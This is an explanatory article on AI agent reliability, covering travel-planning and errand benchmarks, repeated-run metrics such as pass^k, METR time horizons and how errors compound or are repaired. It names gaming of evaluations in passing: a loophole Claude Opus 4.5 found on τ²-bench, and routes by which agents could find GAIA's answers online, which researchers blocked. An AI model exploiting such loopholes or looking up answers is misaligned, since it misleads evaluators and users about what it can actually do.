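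Results were much better on the impossible tasks. A third of these trips require a named place that doesn't exist, a third have no direct flight on a required leg, and a third have a budget below the lowest possible cost. A refusal counts only if it gives the right cause, which GPT-5.6 did on 97.0% of the impossible tasks. The instructions listed the three possible causes, which makes this easier than noticing an unexpected problem. Judging from the published rates, GPT-5.6 also misjudged about 27 solvable trips, presumably by refusing them or failing to submit a plan.

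Qi and colleagues could not test any Claude model because the provider blocked access from their location, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra later. The 46.2% is therefore the best result among fifteen agents in mid-2026, and stronger models may well do better.

### When one booking fixes the next

Some trips are hard to plan because every appointment limits the ones after it. *WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a day in Paris with a 10:00 entry to the Louvre, a gallery that closes at 13:00 and a Eurostar cutoff at 15:20. Lunch has to fit between the gallery and the train. If the restaurant has no table then, the traveller may have to rearrange the whole morning.

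WorldTravel, published in February 2026, has 150 tasks of this type in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. A plan is feasible if it fits the available entry slots and opening hours, gives each visit a minimum length, and leaves enough time to travel and queue. The builders blocked some slots, often until only one itinerary would work, so these trips have tighter schedules than most holidays.

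GPT-5.2 produced a feasible plan for 33% of the tasks when it received the details as text and 19% when it received screenshots of booking pages. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21% with text and 14% with screenshots. Five people with graduate-level education reached about 78% on a sample of 30 tasks, which is a large lead over the best model, though the group was small. By contrast, agents now outscore people on the short desktop tasks of OSWorld-Verified.

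To test whether the models were failing to find information or failing to use it, Wang, Yang and colleagues took the 30 tasks with the most fixed appointments and put every opening time, entry slot and travel time directly into the instructions. GPT-5.2 solved 36.67% of these tasks both before and after the change, so its main difficulty on these trips was arranging the day. Reading booking pages is a separate difficulty, since GPT-5.2 scored 13 points lower on the full set with screenshots.

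Averaged over the models, the share of feasible plans fell from 36.3% on tasks with six or seven time rules to 18.3% with eight or nine and 3.4% with ten or eleven. The paper describes this as a limit on planning at about ten constraints. If the second increase in rules had halved the share as the first did, it would have fallen only to about 9%. Either the models handle many rules at once especially badly, or the tasks with more rules are also harder in other ways. GPT-5.2 did better than average, with 13.5% of its plans feasible at ten or eleven rules.

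As in TREK, the errors cluster. GPT-5.2 satisfied 78% of the time rules on average and produced a feasible plan 33% of the time. If it broke each rule independently, it would produce a feasible plan only 23% of the time with six rules per trip, and most of the trips have more than six. The 33% rate would be expected if a badly placed museum visit breaks several rules at once and leaves other days intact. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the gap with people may have narrowed since.

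### When the traveller changes the plan

The Lisbon family might ask for a plan on Monday and mention on Tuesday that a grandmother is coming. The agent then has to change the rooms, the seats and perhaps the pace, while keeping the budget and everything else the family had settled. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 153 such conversations, with 570 messages in total from simulated users and a fixed dataset covering 40 Chinese cities. After each message, the agent must choose whether to write a plan, ask a question or explain that no plan is possible.

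Two of the scores, both from 0 to 1, measure how well the agent handles changes. Request fulfilment measures whether it has taken in the latest change, and intent preservation measures whether it has kept the earlier requirements that still apply. Of the eighteen models tested by June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score for intent preservation, 0.77, and scored 0.74 for request fulfilment. Gemma-4-31B, a much lighter Google model, scored 0.75 for request fulfilment.

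Gemini's errors depended on the type of change. When users kept revising their own needs, it handled the early updates well, but by the fourth message its score for preserving earlier requirements had fallen to 0.71. When outside events such as bad weather or a closed attraction disrupted the trip, it chose the right sort of response 90% of the time, but its score for request fulfilment dropped to 0.60. It usually recognised that the itinerary had to change but often made the wrong change.

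Results were worst in long conversations that combined several updates with an ambiguous message. Request fulfilment fell to 0.41 at the ambiguous third message, partly because Gemini correctly decided whether to ask a question only 78% of the time.

Gemini's finished plans scored at least 0.95 on dates, hotels, group size and budget, which are facts that people usually enter in a form. Restaurants, transport and attractions scored between 0.81 and 0.84, and comfort and pace scored 0.39. Chen and colleagues also had language models play the traveller and react to each activity, and these simulated travellers reported fatigue in 97% of the plans. People checked the reasons behind a sample of such judgements, but nobody tested the plans by taking the trips. The fatigue figure would be more informative alongside one for itineraries that people had planned for themselves. The low score for pace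 is firmer evidence because it was calculated using fixed rules.

### From a plan to a ticket

TREK, WorldTravel, Trip+ and TravelPlanner all end with an itinerary. The airline tasks in τ-bench are closer to a booking agent's work. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to act on an airline's database, and it must follow a written policy. The grader compares the final state of the database with the expected one.

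Qi and colleagues cite archived τ-bench results of 46.0% on airline tasks and 69.2% on retail tasks. The airline result is close to GPT-5.6's 46.2% on TREK only by coincidence, since the tasks, models and scoring rules all differ.

Comparing databases against a single expected ending can penalise an agent for a solution the test's designers did not anticipate, such as the loophole Claude Opus 4.5 found on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. TREK and WorldTravel avoid this by accepting any plan that satisfies their rules, though an agent can still lose marks because a rule poorly reflects what travellers want.

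Even the airline tasks involve no real money. For the Lisbon trip, planning tests would cover most of the work before checkout, but not the price rise at checkout, the passport names, the payment or the missing confirmation. Saved data removes much of this uncertainty, even when it comes from real services. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses genuine user requests and saved responses from ten real travel tools so that other researchers can repeat the test, which means nothing can sell out while the agent is working. ClawBench uses live websites but also stops before the purchase.

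Planning tests also leave out the person who could correct a draft before paying. TREK's instructions forbid the agent to ask the user anything, and its scorer fails a plan with one short connection just as it fails a plan with five invented hotels. TREK also gave each agent only one attempt at each task, so GPT-5.6's score of 46.2% does not show whether it would get the same trip right twice.

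## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A completion rate of 50% could describe two different AI agents. One might book every trip to Lisbon correctly and every trip to Vienna incorrectly, while the other gets any trip right half the time. A family could safely use the first agent for Lisbon only, but they would have to check everything the second one did. Testers can't distinguish the two agents if they run each task only once.

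### Counting repeated runs

Capability is whether an agent can succeed at a task at all, and reliability is how dependably it does so. Suppose an agent makes n runs at a task and c of them succeed. If someone picks k of those runs at random, pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeded, and pass^k is the chance that all of them did. Researchers average each figure over all the tasks in a test:

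pass@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. If an agent succeeds in three of five runs at a task, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 90%. Three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%. With k = 1 both formulas give the ordinary completion rate, 60%.

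Pass@k suits work where somebody can recognise a good attempt and discard the rest, as mathematicians do with proofs. Pass^k is closer to what a parent needs when handing over the same errand every month without checking the result. But pass^k combines ability with consistency. An agent that fails a task every time scores zero, even though its behaviour is consistent and the parent would soon learn not to give it that task.

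### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates reliability from ability, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. Engineers in those fields define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents, because nobody can list the requests agents will meet or fix the conditions they will work in. Even "failure" is ambiguous when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route. They therefore measure reliability with twelve metrics in four dimensions.

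| Dimension | What it covers | How the Lisbon trip could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost | The same request produces the right flight on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday |
| Robustness | Whether success survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded requests | "Friday morning" works, but "Friday AM" leads to the wrong date |
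| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | The agent reports 90% confidence in good and bad bookings alike |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm follows | The agent pays before the parents have approved the hotel |

The formula for how consistent an agent's outcomes are on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is meant to measure consistency separately from capability.

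The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average.

### Whether reliability has lagged behind accuracy

The final version of the study covers 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The first version, from February 2026, covered 14 released over 18 months. Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because other researchers had found errors in the rest. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random and asked each agent how confident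 it was.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, has since added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. All four are noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

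Most agents cope well with crashed tools and malformed data, yet some stumble when a user phrases the same request differently. Newer models are also better at estimating their overall success rate, but they often fail to identify which runs went wrong. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a typical profile. GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% of its runs and scored a perfect 1.0 for coping with faults. However, in random pairs of one successful and one failed run, it expressed more confidence in the successful run only 56.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

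Some early figures from this project are out of date. In *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Four readers then noticed that the formula gave zero to every task where the runs disagreed at all. After the correction, the scores in the tracker's main table range from 0.55 to 0.87. The team also blocked three ways agents could have found GAIA's answers, including copies of the benchmark posted online.

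How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how one measures it. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and the most accurate has 80.0% and 0.85. The gain in accuracy is much larger, but reliability had much less room to rise. The most accurate agent has about three-quarters fewer failures than the least accurate and about half the shortfall from perfect reliability, so by this measure reliability still lags, but less dramatically.

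The consistency formula also makes progress harder to see. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, above most of its more capable rivals, largely because it fails so consistently. As an agent improves from always failing a task to always completing it, it passes through a stage where its results are mixed and its score is low, even though it is already more useful to the people relying on it.

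Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their tests predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best evidence on repeated runs for December's leading models comes from ShellBench.

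### Three attempts at the same errand

Koc and colleagues had each model attempt every ShellBench task three times in the same harness at the same level of effort. GPT-6 Astra averaged 62.5%. It completed 75.1% of tasks at least once and 48.8% all three times.

If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the results would have been:

at least one success: 1 − 0.375³ ≈ 94.7%

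three successes: 0.625³ ≈ 24.4%

Astra solved twice as many tasks in all three runs as this predicts, but it solved far fewer at least once. Its chance of success must therefore vary a lot from task to task. It succeeded in all three runs on 48.8% of tasks and in none on 24.9%, so the other 26.3% had mixed results. For the average success rate to be 62.5%, about 52% of the runs on those mixed tasks must have succeeded.

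So about half the tasks look dependable, a quarter look out of reach and the rest are close to a coin toss. Three attempts are too few to classify any single task, since a fair coin lands heads three times in a row one time in eight. If every task were either certain to succeed, certain to fail or an exact coin toss, the published figures would fit a split of roughly 44%, 21% and 35%.

By the same arithmetic, another attempt at a task succeeded about 86% of the time if Astra had already completed it once, but only about 23% of the time if Astra had failed. A user who asked again after a failure would usually have seen the agent fail again.

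This variation barely shows in a model's total score. The score of a typical pairing of model and harness had a standard deviation of only two percentage points from one round of attempts to the next, because about as many tasks flipped from success to failure as from failure to success.

| Model | Average completion | All three attempts | Chance that two more attempts succeed after one success |
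|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

The last column is the third column divided by the second. Muse Wonder Full and Claude Opus 5.5 have almost the same completion rate, but Opus is more likely to repeat a success. Results also depend on the harness. Astra's completion rate was nine points lower in Claude Code than in Codex (55.4% compared with 64.7%), but the share of tasks it completed all three times was 17 points lower (37.7% compared with 54.7%).

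The grader may cause some of the inconsistency. Koc points out that the AI judge graded each run only once, and that it sometimes gives a different verdict on the same submission. Such errors can turn three passes or three fails into a mixed result, so the dependable and hopeless groups are probably both somewhat larger than they appear. Correcting for this exactly would require grading the runs again.

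### What happens without the randomness

OSWorld grades its desktop tasks with scripts, so an erratic AI judge can't explain why the results still vary between runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports on an agent built on GPT-5 that attempted each task ten times. It completed about 78% of tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times, so on about 42% of tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

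Randomness in how models produce text is an obvious possible cause of inconsistent results. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and software normally picks one partly at random. An early difference in wording can then lead the agent to a different menu. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three small open models by always choosing the most probable token. They also made the server's arithmetic consistent, because it can otherwise vary slightly depending on what other requests the server is handling.

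With the choice of tokens fixed, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three agents still completed some tasks on one run and failed them on another. Qwen's average completion rate, for example, was 29.3%, well above its pass^3. The remaining differences between runs presumably began on the computer itself, such as when a window opened a moment later.

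Next, each model had to write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then reuse it on every run. Reusing a plan helps only if the plan is good, and the results varied by model. Qwen's pass^3 recovered to 21.9%, about where it had started, while OpenCUA's rose slightly to 18.8% and UI-TARS-1.5's fell back to 16.9%.

In another experiment, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues left the randomness alone and changed the look of the screen. They compared three ordinary runs with a set of three in which two had cosmetic changes that didn't affect the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.2% of tasks on all three ordinary runs, but 55.7% on all three runs in the set with cosmetic changes. GPT-5 dropped from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5 barely changed. Real websites often change their appearance, so even modest sensitivity to such changes would matter to someone who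 books through them.

Plans drawn from earlier runs did more for some models. The researchers first made the instructions clearer, which itself improved reliability. They then turned successful and failed runs into advice for the next attempt. Two rounds of this advice raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude's dipped and then returned almost to its starting point. The method relied on correct labels for which runs had succeeded, but in everyday use a family might not discover a faulty booking until they reach the hotel.

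These gains suggest that agents are inconsistent partly because they choose a different approach each time. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern on other tasks, where agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

### Random and systematic errors

If an agent's mistakes are random, trying again may fix them. If they are systematic, it will repeat them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the mix by dividing error into two parts:

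error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of an agent's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. If an agent gets thirty requests for a flight to Lisbon and books Porto every time, its error is all bias. If it books a different wrong city each time, its error is mostly variance. "Error-incoherence" is the paper's term for variance as a share of total error.

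Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were markedly more random.

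The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected from theory. An agent that acts in the world can rarely do this, because actions such as buying a ticket can't be repeated and averaged.

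None of these tests involved errands, but the same decomposition works on ShellBench's published figures. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, a task with success chance p has a total error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p). Across Astra's tasks, total error averages 0.375 and variance about 0.088, so roughly 23% of its error is random and 77% is systematic. The variance includes the judge's inconsistency, so the agent's random share may be even lower.

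This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, whose main finding is that the random share of errors grows as runs get longer. ShellBench runs typically last one to three minutes, and the models are newer than the ones they tested. Random errors could account for a much larger share of failures on an errand that takes an hour.

An agent that fails systematically may still be capable of the task. GPT-6.1 Sol was far more likely in Codex than in OpenClaw to fail the dinner task solely because it didn't name its sources properly. Repeating the request in Codex would hardly have helped, but changing the software around the model nearly eliminated the problem.

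### From failed errands to general unreliability

It is tempting to conclude from all this that AI agents are unreliable at everything. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Agents fail a large share of everyday tasks.
2. Everyday tasks are easy for a system that can prove theorems, so the failures show that agents apply their abilities unreliably.
3. Whatever makes them unreliable at errands also affects their other work.
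4. The problem will persist as models become more accurate.

If all four are true, then agents are unreliable in general and better models won't cure it.

The premise that agents fail many everyday tasks is the easiest to defend. Astra still fails a quarter of its ShellBench runs when Koc and colleagues drop the most disputable grading criteria, so overly strict grading could explain only some of the failures. One can also object that nobody has measured how people would do on the benchmark.

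The claim that these tasks are easy for agents is much weaker. A task that is simple for a person may require something the agent lacks, such as a sense of which details matter to a family. Astra's three attempts provide a rough test. If it could do every task but did so inconsistently, it should have completed nearly all of them at least once. But about two-thirds of its failed runs were on tasks it never completed in that setup. The remaining third were on tasks it completed in another attempt, and only these failures clearly show an agent failing at something it can do.

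Unreliability at errands may not carry over to all other work. Several suggested causes, such as blocked websites and unstated preferences, have no counterpart in a formal proof, and Princeton's tracker shows that the same agent can be reliable on one benchmark and erratic on another. But *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) found a similar gap between occasional and consistent success in AI research, a very different kind of work, which it scored by exact measures. Its GPT-5 agent improved on the existing methods in only 1 of 15 runs, yet in that run it beat the solution from a paper that a leading conference had singled out. Erratic success is therefore not limited to errands, though the causes may differ.

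The slow rise in Princeton's reliability scores supports the claim that unreliability persists. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still matters as accuracy improves, because two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. They grant that an agent that never fails is reliable by definition, but current agents are far from that point.

Pass^k results are more encouraging. On ShellBench, the models with the highest completion rates were also the most likely to repeat a success. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks than GPT-5 and repeated a larger share of its successes. These results compare models, mostly at a single date, so they don't establish a trend. But they make it hard to argue that accuracy can improve without success becoming more dependable.

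The premise that agents are still unreliable holds up best for predictability. The most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker scores 0.54 at distinguishing its successes from its failures, where 0.5 is chance. Its users get correct results more often than before, but they get little warning when a result is wrong.

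## How errors add up, and what recovery changes

A trip plan with many requirements can fail even if the agent usually meets each one. For the same reason, an agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail most long tasks. But errands are much shorter than the software projects that agents now finish, and a mistake ruins a task only if nobody fixes it.

### One chance of error per step

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, each step is independent of the others, and a single error ruins the task. The agent gets through two steps with probability p × p, and through n steps with probability

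success = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete all twenty steps of the Lisbon trip 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete them all 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time.

Solving for n gives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

n = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step matter more than they appear to. An agent that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing a task of 138 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point, even though the agent could now handle tasks twice as long. In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions but drew a gloomier conclusion, on a slide titled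 "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula supports either view, depending on how close to 1 developers can push p.

Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer. A constant error rate is enough to produce that pattern, because an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes all n steps with probability pⁿ, which falls nonlinearly as n grows.

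### From steps to hours

It is hard to count the steps in a real task, since "book a hotel" could be one step or forty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measures length by the time a person would need. If an agent gets through each minute's worth of work with the same probability p, it gets through t minutes with probability pᵗ. Let T be the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Then p^T = ½, and substituting for p gives

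success at length t = 2^(−t/T)

Radioactive decay follows the same law, so T is the agent's half-life. Under this law, the hazard rate, which is the risk of failing in the next minute given success so far, is constant.

An agent with a half-life of ten hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.2 hours, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is about 0.32. Its success rate would be 90% on tasks of 1.5 hours, 99% on tasks of about nine minutes and 99.9% on tasks of 52 seconds. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

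Ord fitted this curve to results on 170 research and engineering tasks, and it matched them about as well as the more complex curve the testers used. The fit suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took twelve hours, whereas a constant hazard would predict less than 1% at twelve hours. People may be better at correcting their own mistakes, but a sample that mixes stronger and weaker workers would produce the same pattern.

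### METR's time horizons

Ord's data came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an agent six runs at each task, fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time, and finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These lengths are the agent's time horizons. A ten-hour horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, and the agent usually works several times faster.

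METR published the latest estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Estimated time horizons are far shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours.

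All of these numbers are rough. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR (2026) reports that the test suite at the time had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that people had been timed on only five of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves.

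If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that it was only a quarter to a sixth, and in the February figures for Opus 4.6 it is a fourteenth. By either comparison, Ord's formula overestimates the length of tasks that agents can complete at high success rates.

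Differences between tasks can account for this. If half of all tasks had a half-life of one hour and half had a half-life of twenty hours, each with a constant hazard, the combined 50% horizon would be about 3.2 hours and the 80% horizon about 41 minutes, nearly five times shorter. The overall hazard would also appear to fall with length, because the longer tasks that agents still finish would mostly be the easier ones.

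Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that horizon curves cannot establish that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on, since tasks with constant or even rising risk can produce the same curves. Several analysts, including Ord in 2026, had drawn that conclusion from the curves.

Repeated runs are more informative. If the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task, an agent should be about as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of equal difficulty per minute. For five leading models in METR's older data, two successes at the shorter task were more common than one at the longer task. Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the risk rises as a task goes on, although it could also mean that the time humans take is only a rough measure of difficulty. In the newer data, the result depends on how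 METR obtained the human times.

METR's example shows how much tasks of similar length differ. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern on ShellBench, where most errands had the same result in all three attempts.

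Whether an agent succeeds depends on the kind of task as well as its length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that horizons for visual computer use, such as the desktop tasks in OSWorld, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though growing at similar rates. Agents have since passed the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified, so the ratio is out of date, but it shows that a long horizon in software does not guarantee one elsewhere.

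### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

The formula pⁿ assumes that accuracy is the same at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this by separating planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). One of their examples is choosing a flight, where a sensible plan is to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. An agent can have the right plan and still make mistakes carrying it out.

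Their experiment reduced execution to simple addition. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the researchers supplied both the dictionary and the sequence of words, the model didn't have to plan or recall facts from training.

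All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a steady 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy on individual turns was dropping as the task went on.

Either the growing length of the prompt or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect when the record was fully correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain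 another.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier errors. In their reasoning mode, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the record were all wrong or all right. For models that didn't reason, deleting earlier turns from the prompt helped, while telling them to check their own answers only partly fixed the problem.

Reasoning models could also carry out far more steps in one go. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, those lengths correspond to error rates per step of about one in 10,000, one in 2,000 and one in 500.

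The models in these tests date from 2025, and the leading agents of late 2026 reason before they act, so self-conditioning is probably a weaker explanation for failures today. It may still matter in bookings, because Sinha and colleagues also found the effect on more realistic tests, including a simulated online shop. The reasoning models in the addition task did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why wrong answers did not lead to more errors. A booking agent has to refer back, because the hotel dates must match the flights it has already chosen.

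### Errands are short

Agents often fail at short errands, which suggests that length is not the main problem. ClawBench's tasks on live websites took a person a median of 266 seconds, and nine in ten took less than seven and a half minutes. An agent with a half-life of ten hours should complete a 266-second task 99.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a third of the ClawBench tasks. If length alone explained that result, the model's half-life would be under three minutes.

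Newer models show a similar gap between predicted and actual success. If GPT-6 Astra's half-life really is 40 hours, it should finish 98% of tasks that take a person an hour. It scored 62.5% on ShellBench, which the half-life would predict only if each errand took a person about 27 hours.

Length may also be a poor guide to difficulty for tasks as short as these. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a human needs. They found that difficulty barely changed between two and 30 minutes, so a three-minute software task was almost as hard for AI as a half-hour one. Something other than length must therefore determine which of these tasks an agent fails.

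Counting the agent's steps instead of the person's minutes could support the idea that errors accumulate. Successful Sonnet 4.6 runs on ClawBench used a median of 64 tool calls. Over 64 steps, an accuracy of 98.3% per step would produce a completion rate of 33.3%.

All eight models tested on ClawBench failed the same 68 of its 153 tasks. If their failures came only from slips that could happen anywhere, they would be spread fairly evenly across tasks, and models with these scores would all fail the same task in only about 31 cases. Some tasks must therefore contain particular obstacles that stop most agents, whatever their general error rate.

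Software work also becomes harder for agents when the tasks come from an ordinary working day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal results from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. Naam puts this horizon at 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which would make that estimate about 12 minutes.

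Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour work a program can mark right or wrong. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Even so, these are professional research tasks at a company that builds the models, so a short horizon there makes short horizons on errands less surprising.

### Adding recovery to the model

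The formula pⁿ treats every error as fatal, but people make small errors all the time and finish their errands anyway. They notice that they are on the wrong page and go back. Let r be the share of errors that an agent catches and repairs. A step then turns out well if it was right to begin with or if the agent repaired it:

effective accuracy per step = p + (1 − p) × r

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from errors will complete a 30-step task 21% of the time. If it repairs four in five of its errors, it still makes mistakes just as often, but its effective accuracy per step rises to 99% and its success rate on the task rises to 74%.

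| Share of errors repaired | 30 steps at 95% accuracy | 30 steps at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 74% |
| Half | 47% | 86% |
| Four in five | 74% | 94% |
| Nineteen in twenty | 93% | 99% |

Repairing four in five errors is worth exactly as much as making a fifth as many, which is why the 74% appears twice.

The table leaves out errors introduced by checking, since an agent that looks for mistakes will sometimes "correct" a step that was right. If it spoils one correct step in a hundred this way, its success rate over 30 steps drops from 74% to 55%. The table's figures also apply only if the agent can spot an error it has just made, but an agent that misunderstood the request may misunderstand it again when it checks. Judging by ShellBench's repeated runs, most of Astra's failures on errands are the kind that recur when it tries the same task again.

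To repair an error, an agent must notice it, still be able to undo it, and correct it properly. The repair rate r is the product of those three chances, so one low figure makes r low. For example, suppose two agents are both 95% accurate per step, with invented figures for the rest. The first writes software. It notices 90% of its errors, can undo all of those, and corrects 90% of the ones it tries to fix, so it repairs 81% of its errors and completes a 30-step task 75% of the time. The second books travel. It notices only 30% of its errors, can undo 80% of those, and also corrects 90% of the ones it tries to fix, so it repairs 22% of its errors and completes a 30-step task 30% of the time.

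The same underlying skill could therefore produce a strong programmer and a weak travel agent.

### Alarms and undo buttons

Software developers have spent decades making errors easy to notice and reverse. Automated tests fail within seconds when a change breaks something, and version control, which stores earlier copies of the code, can restore the last working one. Travel sites also check some entries, but they cannot detect that a family's trip has been booked for the wrong week.

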